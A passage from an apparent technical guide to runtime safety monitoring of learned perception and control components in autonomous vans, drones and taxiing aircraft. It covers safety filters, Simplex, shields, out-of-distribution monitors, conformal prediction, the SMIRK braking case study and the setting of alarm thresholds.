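The filter then chooses the permitted acceleration closest to the planner's command. If the planner commands 1 m/s² at 60 metres and 20 m/s, the filter changes it to −2.5 m/s². If the planner is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged. When the command also includes steering, the filter finds the closest permitted combination by solving a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, at every step.

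| Distance at 20 m/s | Margin h | Highest acceleration under the filter | Action under Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² | None |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 m/s² | None |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | None |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | Full braking at 5 m/s² |

The table keeps the speed at 20 m/s to make the comparison simple, but a van with a filter would already have slowed down. If its planner keeps commanding 20 m/s from 80 metres onwards, the van passes the 60-metre mark at about 19 m/s and the 40-metre mark at about 16 m/s, and never brakes harder than about 3.7 m/s². The Simplex van stays at 20 m/s until 40 metres and then brakes at 5 m/s² for four seconds.

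The gentler approach loses some speed when the intervention proves unnecessary. If the obstacle moves out of the way when the van is 50 metres from it, the filtered van has lost about 2 m/s, while the Simplex van has lost none. Designers can adjust this trade-off through α. At 20 m/s, an α of 0.5 rules out acceleration within 80 metres of the obstacle, while an α of 2 does so only within 50 metres and leads to harder braking later.

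The filter needs a more detailed model than Simplex does. It has to calculate how each possible command changes h at that instant, so the command must appear in the equation for dh/dt. The distance d would not work as a barrier function, because its rate of change is −v regardless of how hard the van is braking at that moment. In every safe state, the van must also be capable of at least one command that satisfies the condition. In this example, full braking always satisfies it.

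When a filter enforces several limits, there may be no command that satisfies them all. If a pedestrian ahead requires the van to brake at 5 m/s², but a limit meant to protect it from the lorry behind permits only 3 m/s², the filter has no solution. Hobbs and colleagues advise having a backup controller for such cases. They describe a similar conflict in aircraft that use a separate safety function for each hazard. One design deals with the most critical hazard first, so it may avoid the ground by flying into a forbidden zone.

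The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory open to outside users over the internet, shows why a filter can be preferable to a switch. Users upload their own code to control a swarm of small robots, and checking every program beforehand would be impractical. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the laboratory instead filters the robots' commands with control barrier functions, which prevent collisions while changing each experiment as little as possible. This is easier because the robots move slowly in a small arena and a simple model describes their motion.

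### Shields for discrete actions

Some models choose from a list of actions instead of setting a quantity such as acceleration. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced a shield for these models in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error with rewards. The shield stops the model from taking actions that could lead to a forbidden state.

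To see how engineers build one, divide the road into cells. The van can travel at 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step it may go one cell per step faster, keep its speed or go one slower, and then it moves at the new speed. Engineers list every combination of speed and free cells ahead, then remove the hopeless ones:

- First they remove states in which every action causes a crash immediately. At speed 2 with no free cells, even slowing to speed 1 causes a crash. The same is true at speed 3 with one free cell or none.
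- Then they remove states in which every action leads to a crash or to a state they have already removed. At speed 3 with two free cells, slowing down uses both cells and leaves the van at speed 2 with none.
- They repeat this until a pass removes nothing. The remaining states form the safe set.

The shield permits only actions that lead to a remaining state. At speed 2 with three free cells, the van may slow down or keep its speed, but not speed up. The shield can give the model the list of permitted actions before it chooses, or check the choice afterwards and replace it if it isn't permitted. If other road users can move, a state remains only if the van has an action that leads to a remaining state whatever they do.

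A shield needs a finite model of the system and its surroundings that covers everything relevant to the limit. The model does not need equations of motion, but its number of states grows quickly as more is included. With 100 distances and 30 speeds, the van has 3,000 states. Adding one other road user with as many distances and speeds makes nine million. Dividing distance and speed more coarsely reduces the number, but the coarser model must never underestimate the danger, or the shield will permit actions that are unsafe on the real road.

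Shields can also protect a system during training. The usual alternative is to subtract reward for unsafe actions, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee safety during operation and can harm performance if engineers choose the wrong penalty. However, a shielded model that never experiences the consequences of dangerous actions may not learn to avoid them, so engineers cannot assume it will remain safe if they later remove the shield.

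### What a monitor can enforce

Simplex, safety filters and shields all prevent something from happening. The computer scientist Fred Schneider explained why in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He showed that monitors that watch a program as it runs and can only halt it can enforce only safety properties, which in this theory are requirements that something bad never happens, such as "The van never exceeds 20 m/s." A violation of such a requirement occurs at a definite moment and cannot be undone later, so a monitor can act just before that moment.

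A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a van reaching its destination. A monitor can never detect a violation of this property, because the van might still arrive however long it has been standing still. A 30-minute deadline makes the failure detectable, but stopping the van at that point will not get the passenger to the destination.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later studied more powerful monitors, called edit automata, which can also suppress actions and insert new ones. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions until the series is complete and acceptable, then release it. For instance, hospital software could hold a drug order until a pharmacist approves it. Edit automata can therefore enforce some requirements that halting cannot, including some liveness properties. Holding back actions is less useful in a vehicle, because a steering command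 cannot be delayed until the outcome of the manoeuvre is known.

A monitor can also insert an action only if it has a way to produce it. Engineers can program a monitor to apply full braking, but it would need a better detector to insert a correct list of pedestrians. If the van must stop after a fault, the backup controller has to stop it, and engineers have to verify that it can.

Runtime enforcement also cannot cover requirements about averages. For example, "the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000" describes a rate over many encounters, so no single trip can violate it. Engineers have to check such requirements statistically.

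### Drones and a taxiing aircraft

Aviation has gone furthest in turning Simplex into an engineering standard. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) sets requirements for drones that contain a function too complex to certify by the usual methods. It requires an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function around the complex function, all meeting the level of assurance set by the aircraft's safety assessment. The manufacturer may then use software without the usual certification evidence, including components from the car industry, and can upgrade it after approval with fewer changes to the certification.

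The standard is not presented as suitable for every aircraft, and it leaves the integration of hardware and software to other processes. It permits a person to serve as the recovery function, in which case the safe set must account for that person's response time. If a drone flies at 15 m/s and its operator needs five seconds to take over, the switch must occur 75 metres earlier than with an automatic recovery.

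*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft taxiing demonstration that used the 2017 edition of this standard. Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft systems company, built safeguards around a neural network that steered the aircraft by estimating the position of the centreline from camera images. The safeguards had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily.

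The system monitored the cross-track error, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, using three estimates that did not rely on the network. The preferred estimate came from GPS velocity. If GPS was unavailable or less accurate, the system used conventional image processing to detect the painted line. If both were unavailable, it calculated the error from the aircraft's measured accelerations, starting from the last good estimate. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data, and the system used it to decide when to resume normal operation.

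The system issued a normal, slow or halt command based on the aircraft's current cross-track error and the error predicted for the point where it would stop. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance. It also gave the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty, so the aircraft did not have to stop for every brief error.

To test this, the team deliberately used poorly trained networks. One had learned only from morning images and ran at four in the afternoon, and another had learned only from afternoon images and ran at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. He presents the results as pictures, without success rates or counts of unnecessary stops, so they show that the arrangement can work but not how often. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always find monitors and backups that are easier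 to verify than the network. This is relatively easy when the system follows a painted centreline, but harder when it must deal with pedestrians in a city street.

Mathematical proof can cover more cases than a demonstration if the mathematical model of the system is right. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA verified Simplex designs with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. They proved a general rule once and applied it to three drones, treating the learned controller as a black box with a limited speed. The rule requires that the system start safe, stay safe while the monitor lets the learned controller operate, and stay safe under the backup after any switch.

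In one design, a drone meets another flying towards it. Its monitor tracks the gap between them, and its backup moves the drone sideways. If D is the required separation, A the sideways acceleration, V the maximum speed of each drone and τ the longest time between checks, the backup takes over when the gap is no larger than

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

The square root is the time the drone needs to move sideways by D. With D = 10 metres, A = 5 m/s², V = 15 m/s and half a second between checks, this time is two seconds, so the switch happens when the drones are 85 metres apart. Once the drones have passed each other and are more than D apart, the learned controller may resume.

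Another design keeps a drone inside a circular area. When the drone leaves an inner circle, the backup turns it towards the centre and flies it straight back. The ring between the inner circle and the outer limit must be at least as wide as the distance the drone can cover between checks plus the diameter of its widest turn. With a top speed of 20 m/s, half a second between checks and a turning radius of 50 metres, the ring must be at least 110 metres wide.

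The third design makes a drone slow down if it gets too close to another drone ahead. The proof showed that the designers had to limit the time between checks. The switching condition printed in the paper, however, appears to contain an error. Suppose the drones fly at between 5 and 20 m/s, the follower brakes at 3 m/s², the required gap is 10 metres, and the monitor checks once a second. Under the printed formula, the backup takes over when the gap is 46 metres. But the follower could close 15 metres before the next check and another 37.5 metres while braking, so with the required 10 metres it needs a gap of 62.5 metres. The team has published its machine-checked proofs, and a designer should check the formula against them before using it.

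The work produced proofs about models, not flight tests, and the models leave out wind.

### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

A verified safety layer often has to be cautious because it has little information. Certification standards usually prohibit it from using machine learning outputs that nobody can verify. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) propose an exception for automated vehicles and try to prove when it is safe.

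Later work builds on Perception Simplex, a design that compares the output of a learned obstacle detector with that of a conventional lidar method. The lidar method is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at least kx + b tall, where x is the obstacle's distance and k and b are constants of the sensor and the method. From this, engineers derive the maximum speed at which the vehicle can stop for anything the lidar method is guaranteed to detect. If the learned detector misses a critical obstacle, the safety layer brakes the vehicle to a full stop. The safety layer has no information about lanes, so it may also stop for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

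Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication between the safety layer and the planner. The safety layer sends the planner any obstacle the planner missed, and the planner then plans again. If the new plan passes the safety check, the vehicle follows it; otherwise, it brakes. The first theorem establishes that the chosen action is always safe if the check never passes an unsafe action, the vehicle starts in a state from which safe actions remain available, and the safety layer is operating within its stated limits. The second plan needs no separate guarantee because the safety layer checks it too.

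The safety layer may use the learned lane detector to brake for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane, release the throttle for those in an adjacent lane and ignore those further away. Under the second theorem, this preserves the original guarantee against missed obstacles if lane detection is correct and neither detector depends on the other's output. The safety layer may not use learned outputs that feed into the obstacle detector, because a single error in them could mislead both the detector and the safety layer.

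Bansal and colleagues tested the two directions separately, in simulation. The lane information was tested in ten runs for each design and situation:

- With an undetected obstacle in the vehicle's lane, the learned driving model alone crashed in all ten runs. Neither Perception Simplex nor the new design crashed, but both stopped and failed to complete the route.
- With an undetected obstacle near the lane, none of the designs crashed. Perception Simplex completed one route in ten and the new design completed seven.

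In a different simulator with another planner, the vehicle completed 29 of 39 routes when the safety layer could request a new plan. The gain in availability is substantial, but the tests included only stationary obstacles and assumed working sensors. The lane tests also took place in clear daylight without traffic.

The main difficulty is the assumption that lane detection works. Bansal and colleagues defend it by comparing lane detection to brakes, which every such design assumes will work. They argue that a vehicle that loses track of its lane is in danger anyway, and that neither version offers a guarantee in that case. This is reasonable, but the new design gives a lane error another way to cause harm. If the lane detector mistakenly places an obstacle from the vehicle's own lane in the next one, the safety layer releases the throttle instead of braking.

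The paper's third theorem quantifies this drawback. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error reaches the planner, f₂ the probability that an obstacle error does, and f₃ the probability that a lane error reaches the safety layer. If both detectors fail, the probability of a fault in the vehicle's final plan is f₁ with Perception Simplex, f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the new design, and f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer. If, for illustration, f₁ is 0.1 and f₂ and f₃ are both 0.5, these probabilities are 10, 32.5 and 55 per cent.

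How much this matters depends on how often both detectors fail together. Even if neither uses the other's output, they can share a camera, and glare from a low sun could make both fail at once. A team using this design should measure how often such joint failures occur and, if possible, give the lane detector a different data source, such as a map.

### Where the guarantee fails

Each mechanism guarantees safety only if its information about the vehicle is correct. Suppose the van's sensors place the obstacle 5 metres too far away. With Simplex, the van starts braking at 35 metres instead of 40 and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s, even though every component has followed its specification. An allowance for sensor error, as in the earlier 50-metre calculation, prevents the collision only if it is large enough to cover the actual error.

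The model of the van's motion can also be wrong. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, the Simplex van hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The filtered van from the earlier example still stops, because it starts slowing at 80 metres and never needs more than about 3.7 m/s². If the obstacle first comes into view at 45 metres, neither van can stop in time, because both would need to brake harder than 4 m/s².

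Including uncertainty in the model also helps the mechanism. The designers specify a range of possible disturbances, and the filter permits only commands that keep the system safe for every value in that range. For the van, allowing for braking as weak as 4 m/s² moves the Simplex boundary from 40 to 50 metres. A mechanism that simulates its backup manoeuvre can calculate all the states the vehicle might reach instead of a single path. A wider range gives more protection but makes the mechanism intervene more often.

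Switching to the backup controller at a greater distance helps less when the controller itself is faulty. If it steers towards an occupied space, switching earlier only makes the vehicle get there sooner. As the Cruise collision showed, engineers have to test the backup from the states in which the switch will occur.

They also need to decide what happens if the vehicle leaves the safe set anyway, for example because a pedestrian steps out too close to it. The proofs do not cover this case. A badly designed mechanism might do nothing because it can no longer prevent the crash, much as Uber's software withheld maximum braking in Tempe. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a controller that returns the system to the safe set where possible, and they mention work on minimising damage where a collision is inevitable, which for the van means braking as hard as it can.

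The runtime assurance mechanism can itself fail, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that its components send regular signals and that incoming data fall within a plausible range. They also warn that runtime assurance adds cost, parts that can break and new openings for attackers. They advise against using it if a simple controller can do the whole job or engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

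## Detecting when a model's output is unreliable

The mechanisms described so far limit what the van does with the information it has. If the detector misses a pedestrian 60 metres ahead and no other sensor detects an object there, the safety filter calculates a comfortable margin and passes the planner's command on unchanged. To catch this error, the van needs a monitor that checks the detector itself. Most such monitors score how unusual an image is, or how unusual the model's response to it is, and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold that engineers must choose.

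### What can go wrong in operation

Ferreira and colleagues sort the threats to a learned model in operation by the kind of input that causes the error:

- Familiar data. The detector misses an ordinary pedestrian on a clear day. Even the best image classifier in their survey was wrong on about 9 per cent of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection, although these resemble its training images.
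- New object classes. A dog crosses the road, and the model has no class for dogs.
- Changed conditions. Fog, darkness or a failing camera alters the whole image, although the objects in it are familiar.
- Unusual appearance. A lorry lies on its side, unlike any lorry in the training images.
- Deliberate manipulation. Someone paints black lines on the road, and the model interprets them as a lane.

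Inputs unlike the data on which a model was trained can be called out-of-distribution, although researchers disagree about how different an input must be to count. Ferreira and colleagues warn that deliberate manipulation is likely to fool general-purpose monitors, so it needs its own defences.

### Scores from the model's outputs

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) groups monitors by whether they check a network's inputs, internal representations or outputs. Output checks usually require the least computation. The simplest flags any result whose highest softmax probability is below a threshold.

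This works better if the model is calibrated, which means that it is right about 80 per cent of the time when its score is 0.8. Engineers can often improve calibration by dividing the raw scores z by a number T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax formula:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

The engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled images. In the earlier example, the raw scores for "car", "cyclist" and "pedestrian" were 6, 1 and 0. A temperature of 2 lowers the probability of "car" from 0.99 to 0.88. The order of the classes stays the same, so calibration cannot correct a wrong answer. Calibration also holds only on average and for data like the labelled images. A model calibrated in summer may give scores that are far too high in fog.

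Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between raw scores. Scores of 1, −4 and −5 give exactly the same probabilities as 6, 1 and 0, although every class fits the image less well in the first set. The energy score, −log Σ_j exp(z_j), distinguishes the two sets, at about −1 for the first and −6 for the second. A higher energy suggests a less familiar image.

Ferreira and colleagues found that output scores work less well for finding a model's errors than for finding unusual inputs. The scores also suit classifiers better than object detectors, because a detector that misses a pedestrian produces no score for that pedestrian that a monitor could check.

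An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task. If five networks give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.54, but the wide spread shows that the answer depends heavily on which network the van uses. Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar spread from a single network. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on during operation and runs each image through the network several times.

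Both methods take time. If one run takes 25 milliseconds and a new image arrives every 100 milliseconds, the van has time for four runs. Both methods also miss errors that the networks share. If the training images included nobody in reflective clothing, all five networks might miss the same roadworker, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the output was reliable.

### Scores from images and internal layers

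An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from it. Engineers train it on the same kind of images as the detector. It usually rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor uses the reconstruction error as its score:

e = (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)²,

where n is the number of pixel values, x_i is an original value and x̂_i is the rebuilt one.

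This average can hide a small object. A distant pedestrian who covers 1,000 of an image's 360,000 pixels accounts for less than 0.3 per cent of the terms averaged. The autoencoder may also learn different features from the detector, as Ferreira and colleagues point out. It can then perfectly rebuild an image that the detector misreads.

Monitors can instead use the detector's own internal layers, which turn an image into a list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature list f lies from the average μ of the training images:

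D = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated features have averages of zero and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image with features (4, 0) has a distance of 2, while one with features (2, 2) has a distance of about 4.1. The second image is closer to the average in a straight line, but its distance is larger because its second feature is four standard deviations from its average.

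Engineers usually average the features of each class and measure the distance from a new input's features to the nearest average. This method misses errors when the input's features are close to the average for the wrong class. For example, if a cyclist's features closely resemble those of a typical pedestrian, the distance is small and the monitor accepts the wrong label.

A simpler method records which activations occurred in training. One version stores the lowest and highest values of each feature, which together form a box, and flags any image that falls outside it. Another saves memory by storing only which units were on or off. A box can contain combinations of values that never occurred in training. For example, if two features always rose and fell together, an image with one at its maximum and the other at its minimum still falls inside the box. Using several smaller boxes can reduce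 this problem.

Another option is to build the monitor without the training images that the model gets wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that training sets often contain such images, because classifiers are rarely perfect. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues tested this remedy with a box monitor in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these were outliers that stretched the boxes. Removing such images raised the average share of errors the monitor caught from 75 to 77 per cent, while the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at about 68 per cent. The gain is small but requires no extra computation during operation.

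No detection method performs best in every setting. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidance on which internal layer to monitor or how to monitor it. In an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, several methods performed poorly despite good results in their original papers. A team therefore has to test a monitor on its own model and data.

### Checks over time and between sensors

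A consistency monitor follows each detection over time and flags sudden changes in its position, size or label, because people do not vanish, turn into vehicles or jump ten metres between two images. In the seconds before the crash in Tempe, Uber's software repeatedly changed the label it gave the woman, and such a monitor would flag those changes. The van could then slow down for an object that is certainly there, even if its class is in doubt.

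Checking for consistency over time doesn't catch a steady error. If the detector never finds the pedestrian, there is no track whose interruption could alert the monitor. The monitor also needs several images to establish what is normal, and the van travels another 2 metres with each one.

The most direct way to check for a missed pedestrian is still to compare lidar echoes with the detector's list of objects. This can cause unnecessary braking, because an echo may come from a bush or a cloud of exhaust. It also misses cases in which both sensors fail. Dense fog can weaken both, and neither can detect a child behind a parked SUV.

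### Conformal prediction

Most of these scores come without any guarantee. Conformal prediction, which the mathematician Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues developed, offers one. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers, and it controls how often the set contains the correct one. Suppose the van's makers want the correct class to be in the set at least 90 per cent of the time, and they have 99 labelled images that they did not use for training:

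1. For each of these calibration images, they take the probability p that the model gives to the correct class and calculate 1 − p. A high result means that the model did badly.
2. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, q. With n images and a permitted error rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For each new image, the system includes every class for which 1 − p is no greater than q.

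If q is 0.8, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives an object probabilities of 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.35 for "cyclist" and 0.10 for "car", the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist". The planner can then keep a distance that is safe for both. Dario and colleagues list conformal prediction among the methods a monitor can use to reject outputs that are too uncertain.

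The guarantee is

P(correct class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds for any model, but a poor model produces large sets that are of little use to the planner.

The guarantee is an average over all images. If nine in ten images are taken in daylight, the sets could contain the correct class 95 per cent of the time by day and only 45 per cent at night, and still average 90 per cent overall. The guarantee also applies only to objects the detector has found, unless engineers design the method to cover missed objects too.

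When conditions change, the proof no longer applies. In the calibration images, the model gave the correct class a probability below 0.2 no more than about one time in ten. In fog this might happen four times in ten, and the sets would then contain the correct class only 60 per cent of the time. The procedure gives no warning of this, and the sets may even stay small if the model gives high probabilities to the wrong classes.

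Engineers can recalibrate with labelled images from the new conditions, or give more weight to existing calibration images that resemble those conditions. Both remedies require knowing what has changed, so neither helps in the first minutes of unexpected fog. Video causes a similar problem because successive images are not independent. A detector that misreads a cyclist in one image will probably misread the same cyclist in the next, so errors tend to occur in runs.

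### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Much of the research on monitors tries to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should instead detect the inputs on which the model is wrong, which they call out-of-model-scope inputs, because the two sets often differ.

One of their objections is that nobody can define exactly which inputs count as unusual. They brightened the images in a standard test set step by step, and a network's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 80, 55 and then 38. After the first step, the images already differ from the training data, but a monitor that rejected them all would discard mostly correct answers. The network also gets 6 per cent of the original images wrong, and a monitor that checks only for unusual inputs would accept these errors.

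To measure the difference, the researchers paired each of three sets of ordinary images with nine sets of unusual ones. The unusual images showed new classes, were blurred, pixelated or changed in brightness, or contained deliberate attacks. Running every pairing on two types of network gave 54 tests. Because the researchers knew which images were unusual, they could simulate a perfect detector of unusual inputs and count how many of the model's errors it caught.

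Even with new classes, where every answer is wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of the model's errors in most tests. With changed images and attacks, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers. The researchers also compared six real monitors, whose ranking depended on whether the target was the model's errors or unusual inputs. The box monitor was clearly the most cautious only when they counted errors.

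These tests used small images with one label each, so the figures do not apply to a pedestrian detector. The 7 per cent also depends on how many unusual images the test contains, and the share could be much larger on the road. Suppose the model misclassifies the one image in 1,000 that shows a new kind of object, and is wrong on 5 per cent of the rest. It makes about 51 errors in 1,000 images, and a perfect detector of new objects catches one of them.

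The argument is convincing as a rule for judging monitors meant to catch errors. But there is still a good case for checking whether inputs are unusual, because the van's approval is based on tests inside its operating domain. Even if its detector happens to work in snow, nobody has shown that it will keep working there. Input checks can also help engineers find the cause of an alarm. Dario and colleagues point out that an anomaly in a model's internal features may come from a strange image or from the model misreading a normal one, whereas a check on the image alone avoids this confusion.

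They therefore recommend using three kinds of monitor together, and Guérin and Delmas are among the co-authors. Their example is a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- Before the network runs, a domain monitor checks that the aircraft's position and angles are within the approved approach. Its rules are simple enough to verify.
- An input monitor compares the image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges with their usual ranges in the training images.
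- After the network runs, a box monitor checks its internal features for signs of an error.

The team added fog, blur, noise and other defects to 2,212 test images without altering the recorded positions. The domain monitor could not detect these defects, so the other two monitors had to. Training data can also be a poor guide to the operating domain. Only 64 per cent of the 12,212 original training images were inside the approved approach, and the team removed the rest before training.

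Combining checks increases the number of false alarms. If each of the four image ranges excludes 1 per cent of normal images and the properties are independent, the input monitor alone rejects almost 4 per cent of normal images.

### SMIRK, an emergency brake with a monitor

SMIRK is an experimental emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in a driving simulator. Its operating domain is a rural road in clear daylight, with speeds of up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, data and complete safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Even for this simple system, the case required 34 items of evidence.

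It works in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates that the car will hit it in less than four seconds.
2. A learned detector looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder rebuilds the part of the image around the detection. If the mean squared error is above 0.004, the monitor rejects the detection.
4. A set of rules rejects impossible cases, such as a flying pedestrian.
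5. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes fully.

The autoencoder runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it can stop the car from braking for a traffic cone but cannot catch a missed pedestrian. The team chose this design because SMIRK assists a human driver, who can still brake if the system misses someone but cannot counteract sudden, unnecessary braking. A driverless van would have no driver to brake when the system misses a pedestrian.

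The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image, but the background obscured the differences between pedestrians and other objects. Cropping the image around the detection and stretching it to a standard shape worked better. The monitor remained unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

A separate group of engineers then tested the system on images the developers had not used. The images showed a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which had appeared in training.

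| Result on the verification images | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | 210 | 2,972 |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 165 | 2,927 |
| Five-image sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The monitor rejected every cube and pyramid, and reduced false detections from 0.21 to 0.015 per cent of images, well below the limit of 0.1 per cent. But it also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, all within 50 metres, where there is the least time to recover. Of these, 2,546 were of the construction worker. The monitor rejected about one in 27 correct detections of him, probably because he looked unlike the three people in the training images. Guérin and colleagues warn about this kind of mistake, where the input is unusual but the output is right.

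Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements. Its miss rate within 50 metres was 3.2 per cent, below the limit of 7 per cent. But the paper gives conflicting limits for how many five-image sequences may contain two or more misses. The written requirement allows 1 per cent, while the table of results allows 3 per cent. SMIRK with its monitor had a rate of 2.3 per cent, which meets only the 3 per cent limit, although the detector alone meets both.

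In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, the car started braking at the first opportunity every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. The car never braked for the basic shapes in 13 other encounters. The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 pedestrian encounters, so the rejections did not prevent braking there. But four encounters are too few to show that they never would, because SMIRK keeps treating an object as an anomaly once the monitor has rejected it, so a single bad image could cancel the braking for a real person.

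### Forecasting a violation

The monitors described so far all look for signs of an error, whether or not the error affects safety. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) presents a monitor that instead predicts whether the system is about to break a safety limit. This monitor needs only the model's outputs, not its training data or internal layers, so it also suits companies that buy a learned model from a supplier.

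Their main example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway with the help of a neural network and must stay within 5 metres of the centreline. The safety metric is

y = |distance from the centreline| − 5 metres,

so the aircraft breaks the limit when y reaches zero. A forecasting network receives the recent values of y, the recent outputs of the steering network, and fixed conditions such as cloud cover and time of day. It predicts a range of values for y at each of the next h time steps. The monitor raises an alarm if the highest predicted value within that period is zero or more.

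To be cautious, the monitor uses the upper end of the forecast range. Suppose the aircraft is 3.5 metres from the centreline, so y is −1.5. If the middle forecast for two seconds later is −0.4 but the upper end is +0.3, the monitor raises the alarm, even though the aircraft will probably stay within the limit.

The team simulated 1,996 taxiing scenarios of about 200 seconds each. In the test data, 52 per cent of the scenarios violated the distance limit. In many runs, the network followed an imaginary line parallel to the real centreline and more than 5 metres from it. A consistency monitor could easily miss this error, because the network's outputs would look smooth and steady.

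Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting networks on this task and on keeping a simulated car in its lane. In the journal version, published in January 2025, the Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted imminent violations most accurately on both tasks. It did best when it looked ahead only as far as the minimum time needed to react. A longer forecast would give the fallback more time, but forecasts generally become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

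The forecasting network is also a learned model, trained on simulations, so it can fail in conditions the simulations left out. It also needs a reliable measurement of the safety metric. The aircraft can get this from GPS, without relying on the network that steers it. For the van, the metric would be the distance to the nearest pedestrian, and the forecast would have to use lidar distances because the detector's list may leave someone out.

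## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the monitor

Engineers have to decide how high a monitor's score must be before the van reacts. Lowering this threshold catches more of the detector's errors but makes the van brake needlessly more often. No threshold prevents both missed errors and needless braking unless the scores for errors and correct outputs never overlap, which is rare.

### Choosing the threshold

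Researchers often compare monitors with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of errors caught against the share of sound outputs flagged at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound output. The area is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for random guessing.

The van will use only one threshold, but the area under the curve depends mostly on thresholds that nobody would choose. At ten images a second, a monitor that flags 10 per cent of sound images raises a false alarm every second. Suppose monitor A catches half of all errors while flagging 0.1 per cent of sound images, and its curve then runs straight to the top right corner. Its area is about 0.75. Monitor B catches 95 per cent of errors while flagging 10 per cent of sound images, and its curve is straight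 on either side of that point, so its area is about 0.93. If the van can tolerate a false alarm on only one sound image in 1,000, monitor A catches 50 per cent of the errors and monitor B catches about 1 per cent.

Engineers usually set the threshold by scoring a set of labelled images, trying every possible value and keeping the one that does best on some measure. A popular measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are justified) and recall (the share of errors caught). In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tuning with F1 produced a monitor that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments. This can happen when most of the tuning images produce errors. If 90 out of 100 do, rejecting everything gives a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. The paper also tests balancing errors and sound outputs in the tuning set, and replacing F1 with the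 geometric mean of recall and the share of sound outputs accepted, which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

Neither measure takes into account that missing a pedestrian is much worse than stopping needlessly. Engineers can include this directly. Let q be the probability that an output is wrong, given its score, and let C_miss and C_false be the costs of a missed error and a false alarm. An alarm is worthwhile when

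q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the van should react whenever q exceeds 0.001. How bad each error is depends on speed, distance and the traffic behind, so the best threshold does too. Estimating q is the difficult part. It is a calibration problem and has the same weakness when conditions change.

Tuning also requires examples, although a monitor is partly meant for situations that nobody foresaw. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* therefore compares thresholds tuned with and without images of the threat used in the test. A monitor that works only on threats it was tuned on is less useful, because engineers who had images of a threat would normally have trained the model on them too. The van's makers should leave at least one threat out of the tuning data and test the monitor on it.

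### When dangerous errors are rare

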